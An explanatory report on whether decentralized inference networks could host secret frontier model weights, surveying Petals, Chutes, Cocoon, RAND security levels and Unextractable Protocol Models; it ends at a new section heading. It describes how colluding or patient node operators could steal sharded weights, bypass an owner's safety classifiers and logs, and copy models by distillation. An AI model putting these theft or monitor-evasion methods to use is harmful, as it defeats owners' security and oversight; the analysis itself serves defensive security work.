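# Whether decentralized inference networks could safely host proprietary frontier model weights

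## How decentralized inference networks work and what they serve

Inference means running a trained AI model to answer queries. A decentralized inference network does this on computers owned by many independent operators instead of in one company's data centres. The operators may be firms, university labs or anonymous individuals, and many networks pay them in a cryptocurrency. Nearly all the models on these networks are open-weight, which means anyone may download them. Companies such as Anthropic and Google do not offer their strongest models for download. Customers send in questions and get answers, while the model stays on machines that the company controls or has chosen.

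A decentralized network could safely host a proprietary frontier model only if strangers' machines could run the model without the strangers being able to copy it. How hard that is depends on what each machine has to hold, which depends on how a language model runs.

### Weights, layers and tokens

A language model is a long calculation that uses many fixed numbers. Training sets these numbers, which are called weights or parameters. Anyone who has all the weights and the model's design can run the model. BLOOM, released in 2022 by the BigScience research collaboration, has 176 billion weights.

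The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A lookup table turns each token into a list of numbers, which then passes through a series of layers (70 in BLOOM). Each layer combines the list with its own weights and with information about earlier tokens to produce a new list of the same length. These intermediate lists are called activations. The software uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer. A 500-token reply takes about 500 passes through every layer, and the passes must run in sequence because each needs the token produced by the previous one.

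The model processes the prompt in a single pass, then generates the output one token at a time. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls these stages prefill and decoding. During decoding, each layer keeps its results for earlier tokens in an attention cache to avoid recomputing them. For a model the size of GPT-3, the cache for one text of 2,048 tokens takes up 9.6 GB, according to *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023).

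The weights are larger still. BLOOM's weights take up 352 GB at 16 bits each, while a graphics processor (GPU) in a home computer might have 8 to 24 GB of memory. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) puts the requirement at 44 GPUs with 8 GB each, or 22 if the weights are rounded to 8 bits. Models have grown a lot since then, and OpenRouter's catalogue page *Phala* lists Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits each, its weights take up 1.4 TB, which would fit on fifteen 96 GB GPUs with almost no room left for caches.

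A single GPU can run a model too big for its own memory by offloading, which means keeping the weights in ordinary memory and loading a few layers at a time. For BLOOM, this takes at least 5.5 seconds per token because the whole model has to pass through the GPU for each one.

### One query through a split model

Petals, introduced by Borzunov and colleagues in 2022, spreads a model's layers over volunteers' GPUs and sends the activations between them over the internet. This suits the internet because the hundreds of gigabytes of weights stay in place, and each new token requires sending only one list of activations from one machine to the next, which is 24 KiB for a model as wide as GPT-3.

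The user's computer, the client, holds the lookup table (under 3% of BLOOM's weights) that turns the prompt into lists of numbers. Each server holds a run of consecutive layers and announces which ones in a distributed hash table, a directory that the participants maintain jointly without a central host. The client uses its measured delay to candidate servers and their computing speeds to find the quickest chain that covers every layer. It sends the prompt to the first server in the chain, which applies its layers, stores their attention cache, and sends its output to the next server and back to the client. When the last server has finished, the client computes the next token and sends it down the same chain.

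The copies sent back to the client let it recover when a server fails. If a server drops out, its attention cache is lost. The client then finds another server with the same layers and sends it all the earlier inputs to those layers. The replacement rebuilds the cache from these inputs, and generation continues from where it stopped. Borzunov and colleagues tested this in 2023 on a 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, using four GPUs in one machine and simulated failures. In runs of 128 tokens with no failures, their method generated 11.4 tokens a second, compared with 17.1 for ordinary generation. When 1% of transfers failed, their method slowed to 3.38 tokens a second, while ordinary generation, which has to start over after every failure, fell to 0.18.

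Servers also change which layers they hold. A new server takes the consecutive layers where the network has the least capacity, and the others periodically check whether moving would raise total throughput by enough to justify it (20% in the paper's setup). This assumes that any participant may download any layer, which is harmless for BLOOM because its full weights are on a public website. With a secret model, an operator who kept a copy of each set of layers before moving on would eventually have the whole model.

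BLOOM ran at 0.83 tokens a second on fourteen real servers in Europe and North America, so a 100-token answer took about two minutes. Llama 2 70B, a smaller model from Meta, reached 2.29 tokens a second in a controlled test on three modest GPUs. Both were much faster than offloading, but too slow to satisfy people used to commercial chatbots. Cutting bandwidth from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s barely slowed BLOOM on three strong servers, from 1.71 tokens a second to 1.66. Delay mattered much more. Raising the round-trip time, the time a message and its reply take between two machines, from under 5 milliseconds to 100 added about 0.2 seconds per token with three servers and about 0.95 seconds with twelve. Each token requires computation on every machine in the chain, one after another, so long chains over long distances are slow even with fast GPUs.

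Parallax, which the company Gradient built with university researchers, keeps this arrangement and plans it better. Before requests arrive, its scheduler assigns layers to GPUs one region at a time, so that chains stay short and local. For each possible number k of complete model copies it computes a score,

Z(k) = k^α / (T + (s/k) · r),

where s is the smallest number of stages that k copies need in total, T is the average computing time for a copy, r is the average delay of a hop from one stage to the next, and α sets how much extra copies count. More copies mean more users at once, which raises the top of the fraction; more hops per copy mean slower answers, which raises the bottom. The scheduler takes the k with the highest score. Then, for each request, it looks for the fastest path through the layers, and the path may join pieces of different copies. GPUs republish their speeds and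 delays every second or two, so a machine that leaves soon disappears from the directory, and a new one gets the layers that are shortest of capacity.

Tong and colleagues measured up to 3.6 times the throughput of HexGen, an earlier research system for mixed hardware, and 1.58 times on average. Their paper describes volunteer nodes, but they tested on seven gaming GPUs running Qwen3-32B in several data centres, an average of 10 milliseconds apart. Kimi K3 has almost ninety times as many parameters. The result is decent evidence that good scheduling helps, but little evidence of how a frontier-sized model would perform when spread across strangers' homes.

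Software of this kind is now easy to get. Gradient first released *Parallax* publicly in October 2025, and SwarmLLM, a small project from 2026, lets two machines behind ordinary home routers run a model together. On GitHub, Gradient pitches Parallax as a way to "build your own AI cluster anywhere", which suggests people pooling machines they already trust. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) explores using splitting to protect a model, so that its full weights are never available to any one participant.

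### Whole copies and rented machines

Chutes and Cocoon, two commercial networks, avoid the delay problem by keeping a complete copy of the model on each node, meaning one machine or one tightly wired cluster, instead of splitting it across the internet. Different queries go to different nodes, and only the query and the answer travel over the internet.

Cocoon, the network of the messaging company Telegram, settles payments on the TON blockchain. COCOON describes a design in which a client program sends a query and a payment to a proxy, the proxy picks a worker with the right model, and the worker runs the model and returns the answer. The proxy and worker both run inside secure hardware, a processor feature meant to hide data from the machine's owner. Anyone with a suitable GPU server can become a worker. The Cocoon team still operates the proxies and manages the register of approved models,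 so those parts of the network are much less decentralized than the workers.

Chutes runs on Bittensor, a blockchain that rewards operators, called miners, with tokens. Chutes' *Confidential Compute for AI Inference* (2025) describes the miners as "anonymous and permissionless", meaning nobody vets them or asks who they are. They still need powerful hardware, because a whole-copy node has to hold the entire model. Chutes' *Please excuse our absence from Proof of Talk in Paris* (2026) announced the company's first nodes with B200 and B300 processors, NVIDIA's flagship data-centre GPUs. The first model on them was NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters. Given these hardware needs, an anonymous operator may well be a business with a rack in a data centre.

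Copying a secret model whole to each node seems to expose it more than splitting its layers across nodes. A Petals server operator has only some of the layers, while a Chutes or Cocoon node operator has all the weights on site, though secure hardware restricts access to them.

Akash and io.net are closer to rental markets. DEXTools' *What Is Akash Network?* explains that on Akash, a tenant posts a description of the machine it needs, providers bid, and the tenant accepts a bid and gets a lease. The tenant decides what to run, and may load a whole model onto one machine or split it across several. Either way, whatever it loads sits on hardware that the provider controls. Both companies have since added a ready-made inference service on top of their markets, which looks much like Chutes to a customer.

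### The models on offer

In early November 2026, Chutes' *Pricing* page featured ten models: three Qwen models from Alibaba, two each from DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM), and one Gemma model from Google. Google releases Gemma openly, unlike Gemini. All ten models ran on secure hardware. The largest was Kimi K3, so size alone does not keep a model off such a network.

Cocoon offered much less, at least early in the year. A developer who tried it for the technology site Habr in February 2026, two months after launch, found only two models listed, Qwen3-32B and ByteDance's translation model Seed-X-PPO-7B. The article gives the number of workers as about four in one place and roughly sixteen in another. The network was tiny by either count, and the developer suspected that Telegram was mainly serving its own needs.

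Murty's *AkashML*, which announces Akash's inference service, says it "serves only open models", with Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B available at launch. *IO Intelligence Overview* describes io.net's models as "pre-trained open-source models". GenLayer's *io.net* listed more than 25 of them in June 2026, while Mastra's *IO.NET* listed 17 in August. Phala, a network built on secure hardware, offered twenty models through the reseller OpenRouter in early November. The only OpenAI model among them was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for download, and there were no Anthropic or Google Gemini models.

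None of these services lists a proprietary frontier model, though some want to host proprietary models. Chutes invites businesses to run "closed-source or licensed models on dedicated infrastructure", but names no customer or model using the service. Its self-service version, Private Chutes, promises to isolate the customer's own code and weights on secure hardware. In November it offered one class of GPU, a 96 GB card at $2.25 an hour. One such card can hold a company's private version of a mid-sized open model. Kimi K3 would need at least fifteen, linked closely enough to work as a single machine.

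NVIDIA has described a similar scheme on Super Protocol, a decentralized cloud, where a model's owner uploads it to distributed storage and leases it by the hour for use inside secure hardware. This worked example does not include a frontier model. The idea dates back at least to 2024, when *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing* proposed that owners of proprietary models deploy them on a decentralized network in this way.

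Public lists can't fully show what these networks run, because a tenant on Akash, for example, doesn't have to disclose what it has loaded. Some firm's proprietary model is quite possibly running on one of these networks now. But there is no public case of an owner entrusting one of them with a frontier model whose weights it withholds from the public, so there is no track record to examine.

### Why public weights are no test of secrecy

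The lack of reported thefts of open models from these networks shouldn't change an owner's estimate of whether the networks can keep proprietary weights secret. Chutes serves trillion-parameter models on strangers' machines, and nobody complains of stolen weights, but nobody has a reason to steal files that are free to download. We would almost certainly hear of no thefts whether or not the network could keep a secret.

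These networks also aim to protect users rather than model weights. COCOON's listed key goals are to let GPU owners earn money, keep requests and responses private, let clients check that the right model answered, and handle payment through the blockchain. Keeping weights secret is not among them. When discussing privacy in Petals, Borzunov and colleagues worried that the servers holding the first layers might reconstruct the user's text. Recent cryptography for open models has the same focus. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes how to protect the client's data when the weights are already public.

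A long record without known breaches of users' prompts would be slight evidence that a network could protect model weights. Prompts are secret, some are worth stealing, and secure hardware that hides them from a machine's owner can hide weights in the same protected memory. But an operator can read other people's prompts for years without anyone finding out, and breaking into one machine yields only some users' conversations, whereas with a proprietary frontier model it would yield the entire model.

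Some of the networks' safeguards depend on the weights being public. A customer who pays for a large model needs to know that the operator hasn't substituted a cheaper one, and the usual check is to compare the model with the published original. For each model, engy, another service on Bittensor, publishes a Merkle root, a short fingerprint of the weights that anyone can recompute from the public files. Chutes has miners hash random slices of the weights, and ties each output to the model's exact name and version on Hugging Face, the main public library of models. Cocoon lets anyone rebuild a model's package from its public name and compare the result. If the weights were secret, outsiders couldn't recompute these fingerprints from the originals. The owner, or someone the owner trusts with a full copy, would have to supply the reference values, and everyone else would have to trust that they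 were correct.

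## What safe hosting of secret weights would require

Without a track record, an owner would have to decide in advance what a network must achieve before any weights go onto it. Five tests cover most of what matters:

1. Secrecy: no coalition of operators below a stated size can learn the weights.
2. Collusion: a coalition of that size is unlikely to form and expensive to assemble.
3. Correctness: customers get the answers that the owner's model would really give.
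4. Control: the owner can still filter and log use, and can withdraw it.
5. Usability: the speed and price are good enough for people to use the service.

None of these demands perfection, because owners don't host their models in perfect safety now. The fair comparison is with what they already do.

### How well owners protect weights today

The usual standard for protecting model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organization. It lists 38 ways to steal a model and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by which attackers a system at each level could probably keep out.

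| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the suggested measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted "spray and pray" attacks | Access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, every copy monitored |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Few central copies, no third-party access, two independent layers of defence |
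| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Secure hardware that resists physical attack, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Isolated networks or purpose-built hardware, eight layers |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Some of the experts it interviewed thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. The levels are a rough scale, and RAND does not offer them as a certification.

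Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the ASL-3 safeguards the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. They are meant to protect against criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and ordinary employees. They are not meant to stop states that target Anthropic specifically, or "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. This seems to put ASL-3 above SL2 but a little short of SL3, which does cover such insiders.

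The position was similar in 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's commentary on the company's document, reports that Anthropic still excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel methods, and said that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop them. Anthropic does want the industry to go further, and names SL4 in its industry-wide recommendations, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

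Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its recommended security level on what a model can do. For models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends SL3 for models that have substantially sped up AI development, and SL4 for models that could replace any of its own AI research teams at similar cost. These are minimums for the whole field. Google says its own security may exceed them, so readers can't infer from them what level Google has reached.

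Outsiders can't check much of how AI labs protect their weights. Anthropic's August document lists ten controls on its weights but redacts the caveats on six, without identifying which six. The leading labs can probably keep their weights from criminals and most of their own staff, but probably not from a determined major state. A decentralized network that did as well should count as meeting the secrecy requirement.

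Keeping weights secret on a decentralized network would be hard because node operators have permanent physical access to the machines that process them. This makes an operator most like a sophisticated insider, which the ASL-3 security standard isn't designed to stop. A lab has few people with such access and has vetted them, while node operators on Chutes are anonymous.

Anthropic's models already run in partners' environments, and Anthropic requires those partners to match its own controls, including insider-threat protections, audit logs and penetration tests. The partners are known companies that have agreed to these terms. RAND's SL3 is stricter and allows no third-party service any access to the weights. A decentralized network could meet that standard only if its nodes could run the model without giving their operators access to the weights. Secure hardware and cryptography are supposed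 to make this possible.

### Limits on outgoing data

Because frontier weights are very large, an owner can slow their theft by restricting how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold them. Anthropic introduced such restrictions in 2025, calling them "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". Even if a thief has already broken in, the slow transfer and unusual traffic give the security team a chance to notice and stop the theft.

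If a thief copied 1 TB of weights at 1 MB per second, the theft would take about 11.6 days. Rounding 16-bit weights to 4 bits would cut that to under three days, and the rounded model would still work decently. The thief might not need the whole model either. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. RAND warns that even a quarter of such a model might be dangerous, and copying a quarter of the rounded weights would take about 17 hours. RAND therefore advises owners to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file.

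RAND's suggested limits are much tighter than 1 MB per second. At SL3, researchers who can run any code on the weights might together be allowed to send out less than 1% of the weights' size per year. At SL4, hardware such as low-bandwidth cables limits all traffic leaving the protected site to perhaps 5% of the weights' size per year. For 1 TB of weights, that is 1.6 KB per second, so stealing all of them would take twenty years.

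The limit also restricts the model's answers, which have to leave through the same cables. At roughly four bytes per token, 1.6 KB per second is about 400 tokens a second for the whole site, which is very little for a popular chatbot. RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about rate limits. Some considered them extremely useful with almost no downside, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. RAND says that the right threshold needs more research.

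Limiting outbound bandwidth can't protect the weights on an outside node. If the node holds a whole copy, the full terabyte has already left the owner's building, and the operator can remove the disk or plug in another cable. Encrypting the copy so that only secure hardware can read it helps, but a thief with the encrypted copy then needs only the decryption key from that hardware. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, far too small for any bandwidth limit to stop. If the owner instead splits the weights among several operators, those who collude can combine their pieces over any connection they like or by posting hard drives to each other.

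RAND's follow-up report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes weights as easier to guard than the know-how behind AI models, because an owner can isolate them as a single digital object. Spreading weights across strangers' machines removes that advantage, so encryption, secret sharing or tamper-resistant hardware would have to provide the protection that slow network connections provide now.

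### How many people it takes

The secrecy test specifies a coalition size because any arrangement fails if enough people cooperate against it. Labs already set such thresholds. At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access then expires automatically. At SL4, RAND calls for guards and digital systems that prevent even two people acting together from reaching the machines without further approval. Two or three people may therefore be enough to steal a lab's weights, but the lab knows who they are, has checked their backgrounds and can have them prosecuted.

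A network that knows less about its operators could try to compensate by requiring a larger coalition to extract the weights, which is why the collusion test is separate. A scheme that withstands nine colluding nodes out of ten can still fail, because one person may own all ten. The cost of getting real strangers to collude depends on what they earn and what they stand to lose, which a later section estimates.

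An attacker could also control a coalition of nodes without their operators' cooperation. If all ten nodes run the same software, one good exploit may be enough to take over all of them. RAND similarly calls for independent layers of defence, so that each holds even if all the others fail. Ten nodes running the same program lack that independence.

The secrecy test must treat a rounded copy of the weights as a leak, along with any part of the model large enough to be useful. The weights must stay secret for as long as the model is worth stealing, because a leak can't be undone. Keeping the model's design secret may not help, because a thief might infer it from the weights, as RAND notes.

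### Correct answers, control and usable speed

A dishonest operator who can alter the calculation could do worse than substitute a cheaper model. They could plant faulty code in a customer's answers or remove the model's safety training. Google treats unauthorized modification of weights as a danger alongside theft because it could remove safety training. An owner hosting its own model can regularly compare the running software with a protected master copy, as RAND recommends at SL3. On a decentralized network, the owner would have to rely on evidence from machines whose operators have a motive to fake it.

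Control matters because much of a frontier model's safety lies outside its weights. Anthropic runs separate models, called classifiers, that read inputs and outputs in real time and block help with biological weapons. It also uses slower monitoring afterwards to find what the classifiers missed, and aims to close newly found loopholes within days or weeks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Fable 5, which is on general release, and Mythos 5, which is invitation-only because of its skill at cyberattacks, have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers. An operator who could run Fable 5 without those classifiers would have something close to Mythos 5.

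Anthropic's own control has failed at times. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological classifiers did not run on traffic from outside contractors who rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges in that period. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. A later review of the transcripts Anthropic had kept found no evidence of worrying misuse.

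In April 2026, contractors at other vendors obtained a key that gave them access to restricted models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, but an owner can't disable stolen weights the way it can disable a stolen key.

A network would have to preserve this ability to see and stop misuse, which conflicts with the privacy some networks sell. Cocoon, for example, promises that nobody else will see a user's requests. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because the steps of a cyberattack can each look harmless until someone views them together. The owner would need to either receive prompts before the network does or run its filters and logs inside whatever protects the weights. It would also need a way to stop the nodes from running the model when it withdraws permission.

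Usability belongs among the safety tests because owners and operators will be tempted to loosen a protection that makes the service too slow or expensive to sell. A person reading 240 words a minute takes in about five tokens a second, so a chatbot has to produce text at least that fast. Petals generated 0.83 tokens a second with BLOOM. An AI agent that writes software all day needs to be much faster. Some customers might pay twice the normal rate for a network they prefer, but hardly anyone would pay a thousand times the normal rate.

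### Copying a model by asking it questions

A customer can sometimes learn about a model, or train an imitation of it, without access to the weights. RAND includes both methods in its list of 38 attack methods, but they differ from weight theft in what the attacker gets and in which defenses work.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered real weights through ordinary paid access. They targeted the model's last step, which multiplies a list of activations by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. There are tens of thousands of scores, but they all depend on the same much shorter list. With enough queries, an attacker can find the list's length and then reconstruct the matrix, apart from some mathematical ambiguity. The researchers spent less than $20 to extract the whole matrix from two small OpenAI models, ada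 and babbage, whose lists had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. They estimated that extracting the matrix from gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. This matrix is only a small part of a model, and nobody could run the model with it alone.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, has become a much bigger problem. In *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024), researchers used it to build cheap imitations of the text-search models that OpenAI and Cohere sell. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that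 model within 24 hours.

The total averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a limit on each customer would have achieved little. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking across accounts for repetitive prompts, shared payment methods and linked internet addresses. It has since started rewriting some of the model's reasoning before showing it to customers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, this clearly reduced a copycat model's gains in coding and hacking, but results in biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defence as "not yet highly robust".

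Hiding the weights from the hosts would stop neither kind of copying, because both use only the answers, which customers must receive. A network that accepted cryptocurrency from anonymous customers and concealed their prompts would make matters worse, because the owner would lose most of the clues that Anthropic relied on. If the owner kept control of accounts, filters and logs, and used the network only for computation, distillation would be about as hard as it is now.

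Distilling a model is also usually less useful to an attacker than stealing its weights, which gives them the model itself. Distillation takes a large set of the model's answers and a training run, and the result may still be less capable than the original. Anthropic expects that as it makes distillation harder, stealing the weights will become more attractive.

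## Splitting the model among nodes without encrypting it

Plaintext sharding is the lowest-overhead way to try to keep node operators from stealing a model. The owner splits the model into parts and gives each operator only one, unencrypted, so the nodes can compute at full speed. Petals already works like this, though its aim is to fit large models onto small GPUs. In *A Third Path*, Long (2025) argues that if everyone holds only a piece, nobody can set the model up somewhere else, so the people who supplied the computing power can charge for its use. Long founded Pluralis Research, a company that trains language models on volunteers' GPUs.

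Splitting the model keeps the full weights from an operator who acts alone and always holds the same part, but not from a group whose members together hold all the parts, or from a single operator who moves from part to part.

### One holder of each part is enough

A node must hold its share of the weights in memory in readable form to multiply activations by them. The node's operator controls the machine and can copy those weights without any other node detecting it. Anyone who collects one copy of each share has the whole model.

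A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 1 TB. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes a real model of about this size. Suppose the owner cuts the weights into 20 parts of 50 GB and puts ten copies of each part on separate nodes, for a total of 200 nodes. A thief needs 20 of the 200 operators to cooperate, one for each part, and if one refuses, the thief can ask the nine others who hold the same part.

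One colluder could download all the parts, a terabyte in total, in a little over three hours at 703 Mbit/s, the median download speed among volunteers in a public training run that Pluralis held in 2026. Even without combining the parts, the colluders could pass activations among their own 20 machines and run any query they liked, without the owner's filters.

A network that splits a model among nodes needs several copies of each part because nodes keep leaving. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a run in which Pluralis trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days. The 330 contributed nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, about 15 departures a day. Pluralis split the model into seven parts and kept roughly 8 to 16 copies of each so that training could continue when a node left. An inference network with only one copy of each part would stop answering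 whenever any of its nodes went offline.

Spare copies make theft much easier, though. The table shows how likely a thief is to find a seller for each of the 20 parts, assuming every operator independently has some chance of being willing to sell a copy.

| Chance that an operator would sell | One copy of each part | Ten copies of each part |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 billion billion | 0.02% |
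| 20% | 1 in 95 trillion | 10% |
| 30% | 1 in 29 billion | 56% |
| 50% | 1 in a million | 98% |

Cutting the model into more parts would help, but each extra part adds another hop over the internet for every token.

The table also assumes each node has a different owner. To make fake identities harder to create, *PlanetServe* (2025), a design for a decentralized inference network, reserves the nodes that check answers for organizations with real-world identities, but this means not everyone can run those nodes.

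Long and colleagues point out that a thief with most of a model might be able to retrain the missing layers for a fraction of the original cost, though they don't estimate the fraction. This weakens the obvious defence of keeping a few layers on the owner's machines. Pluralis ran the first and last parts of its model itself, though it did so to keep connections stable. Keeping back more layers would make retraining harder but leave less work for the network.

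Patience can also take the place of accomplices, as with the Petals servers that change layers. If the network reassigns nodes at random, Long and colleagues put a thief's chance of having held every part at

[1 − (1 − p)^(Rt)]^S,

where p is the share of nodes the thief controls, R is the number of copies of each part, S is the number of parts and t is the number of rounds of reassignment. In the illustrative network, a thief with just two of the 200 nodes has about an 88% chance of having seen all 20 parts after 50 rounds. Leaving and rejoining wouldn't look suspicious. Of the 208 clients that Pluralis admitted to its run, counted by internet address, 106 came back at least once, and its admission server assigned newcomers to whichever part was short of nodes.

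### Making old copies useless

Long and colleagues designed Unextractable Protocol Models to stop an attacker from collecting the model's parts over time. Every so often, neighbouring nodes change their weights in matching ways. The model's output stays the same, but a part copied before the change doesn't work with a part copied after it.

A small example with two matrices shows why the output survives. Suppose the first operator's matrix A turns a query x into two activations, (1, 3). The second operator's matrix B has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), so the output is 1 × (2, 0) + 3 × (1, 1) = (5, 3). Now let T be a matrix that swaps two numbers. The first operator replaces A with AT, which turns the activations into (3, 1). The second replaces B with T⁻¹B, where T⁻¹ undoes T, and this swaps the rows of B. The output is now 3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (2, 0), which is still (5, 3). A thief who copied A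 before the swap and B after it would get 1 × (1, 1) + 3 × (2, 0) = (7, 1), which is wrong. In general,

(xAT)(T⁻¹B) = xAB

for any T that has an inverse.

A swap is easy to guess, so the real method uses random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the entire list of activations. In Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models tested, the list has 2,048 numbers and can be rotated in infinitely many ways. Each new transformation is applied on top of the earlier ones, so a thief who copies two parts at different times needs the product of all the transformations made in between to align them. Long and colleagues call this product the bridge matrix.

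Two neighbouring nodes both know the latest transformation, so a thief could bridge a gap of one step. To prevent this, newcomers must wait two steps before they start work. The structure of language models helps too. Each layer adds its input back to its output, and because of this shortcut some weights in every part depend on the transformations at both of its ends. A thief therefore needs all the parts from within three consecutive steps. Long and colleagues put the chance of getting them, over t steps, at approximately

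(t − 2) × (3pR)^S.

The suggested limit for 3pR is about 0.2, which keeps the chance small even over very many steps. With ten copies of each part, the thief would have to control less than 0.67% of the nodes, or at most one node in a network of 200. A large reserve of waiting nodes would lower p, but a small network could tolerate very few nodes controlled by the thief.

The paper also recommends keeping each node on the part it was first assigned. Together with the waiting period, this stops a thief from moving between parts quickly enough to use the copies, so the thief needs a node on nearly every part at the same time. In the illustrative network, a thief who could have carried out the theft with two nodes over time now needs around 20 at once.

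### What the transformations cost

The measured overhead is low. Long and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 1B on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and assumed a transformation every 30 seconds. Latency rose by about 3%, network traffic by 0.1% and GPU memory use by 10%.

Long and colleagues checked accuracy by applying 10,000 transformations to Llama 3.2 1B and to Qwen 2.5-0.5B. With 32-bit weights, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by less than 0.01. With 16-bit weights, rounding errors built up until the models were useless. They fixed this by keeping a more precise master copy on disk, transforming that copy, and loading a freshly rounded version onto the GPU each time. Accuracy then held steady through all 10,000 transformations, or about three and a half days at one every 30 seconds. Their error analysis suggests that it would hold for much longer.

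It is less clear whether the overhead would stay low for a frontier model. A 50 GB part in the illustrative case has 50 billion weights, so a 64-bit master copy would take up 400 GB. Because the method changes every weight, the node would have to read, transform and rewrite the whole copy every 30 seconds. This requires more than 13 GB a second in each direction, which is faster than most single drives can manage. The owner could order transformations less often, but new nodes would then wait longer to replace those that had left. With one transformation an hour, a replacement would sit idle for two hours.

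All the experiments were simulations on single machines. Long and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that actual latency and traffic would depend on the network. They also left out side-channel attacks, in which a thief learns secrets from things like timing.

Pluralis doesn't seem to have used the method in public yet. Avraham and colleagues present it as an extension of their training system, but they trained with the AdamW optimizer, which the method can't support, so their run presumably didn't use it. Pluralis Research's *Overview* of the system describes defences against participants who try to disrupt training as "not yet implemented". The largest run in Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?*, Pluralis-13B from September 2026, is just over 1% of the size of the illustrative model. Nobody appears to have published an attack on Unextractable Protocol Models, but there has been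 no valuable model to steal.

### Whether operators delete the transformations

One of the two nodes at each boundary generates the transformation and sends it to the other. Both apply it and are then supposed to delete it, but nothing forces them to. An operator who stayed at a boundary and kept every transformation could multiply them together to get the bridge matrix, which would make old copies from both sides of that boundary fit together again. The published estimates of a thief's chances assume this doesn't happen, since they include only one-step bridges.

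Having the owner generate the transformations wouldn't solve the problem, because a node can often work out a transformation by comparing its weights from before and after the change.

### Realigning old copies

Long and colleagues tested whether a thief could repair a mismatched set of parts by training it further. They applied different transformations to each layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and joined the layers together. The resulting model had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. Reducing it to 20 took at least 60% of the computation needed to reach that level from scratch, and reducing it to 17 took about 80%.

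Pluralis Research's *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* had set a stricter goal, that stealing the weights should take more computing power than training the model. Even so, needing 60% of the training compute would put off most thieves. A volunteer with a few gaming GPUs can't pay for 60% of a frontier training run. A rival company or a state might be able to pay for a full run, and could save up to 40% by stealing the weights instead.

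The 60% figure also applies only to the best training attack that Long and colleagues tried. They mismatched every layer, whereas a model split into 20 parts would have only 19 mismatched boundaries, with long runs of intact layers between them. The unknown transformations contain far fewer numbers than the model, so a more efficient method of recovering them may well exist.

A thief could also solve for the bridge matrix if identical inputs reached a boundary at two different times and the thief recorded both sets of activations. Long and colleagues consider this impractical, arguing that inputs vary too much to repeat by chance and that the network could catch a node planting false activations by comparing them with normal ones. They didn't test either claim. The first is also weaker for inference than for training, because customers choose their own prompts and an operator can be a customer.

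### Everyone copying at once

The transformations must always cancel for the model to work. If 20 operators with one part each copy their parts during the same interval between transformations, they therefore have a complete working model without realigning anything. Operators who can agree on a price can presumably also coordinate when to make the copies.

Long and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that any attacker or coalition controls far fewer nodes than the network has. They acknowledge that security weakens if a large portion of the participants is dishonest. In the illustrative network, however, 10% of the operators could have the whole model between them, even if all the others were honest. The cost of recruiting that 10% depends on what operators earn, but the transformations add almost nothing to it.

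The method also does little to help the owner control the model. Long and colleagues warn that nobody could inspect or disable a model protected this way, and that the method could help people run harmful AI services without fear of a takedown. The owner of a proprietary model could still inspect its own full copy. But the nodes carry out the transformations among themselves, so enough of them could keep running the model after the owner withdrew permission.

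Both plaintext sharding and Unextractable Protocol Models leave each operator with real, usable weights. Secret sharing is stronger in this respect because each operator holds only random-looking numbers, which reveal nothing about the weights until enough operators combine them.

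## How secret-shared inference hides weights

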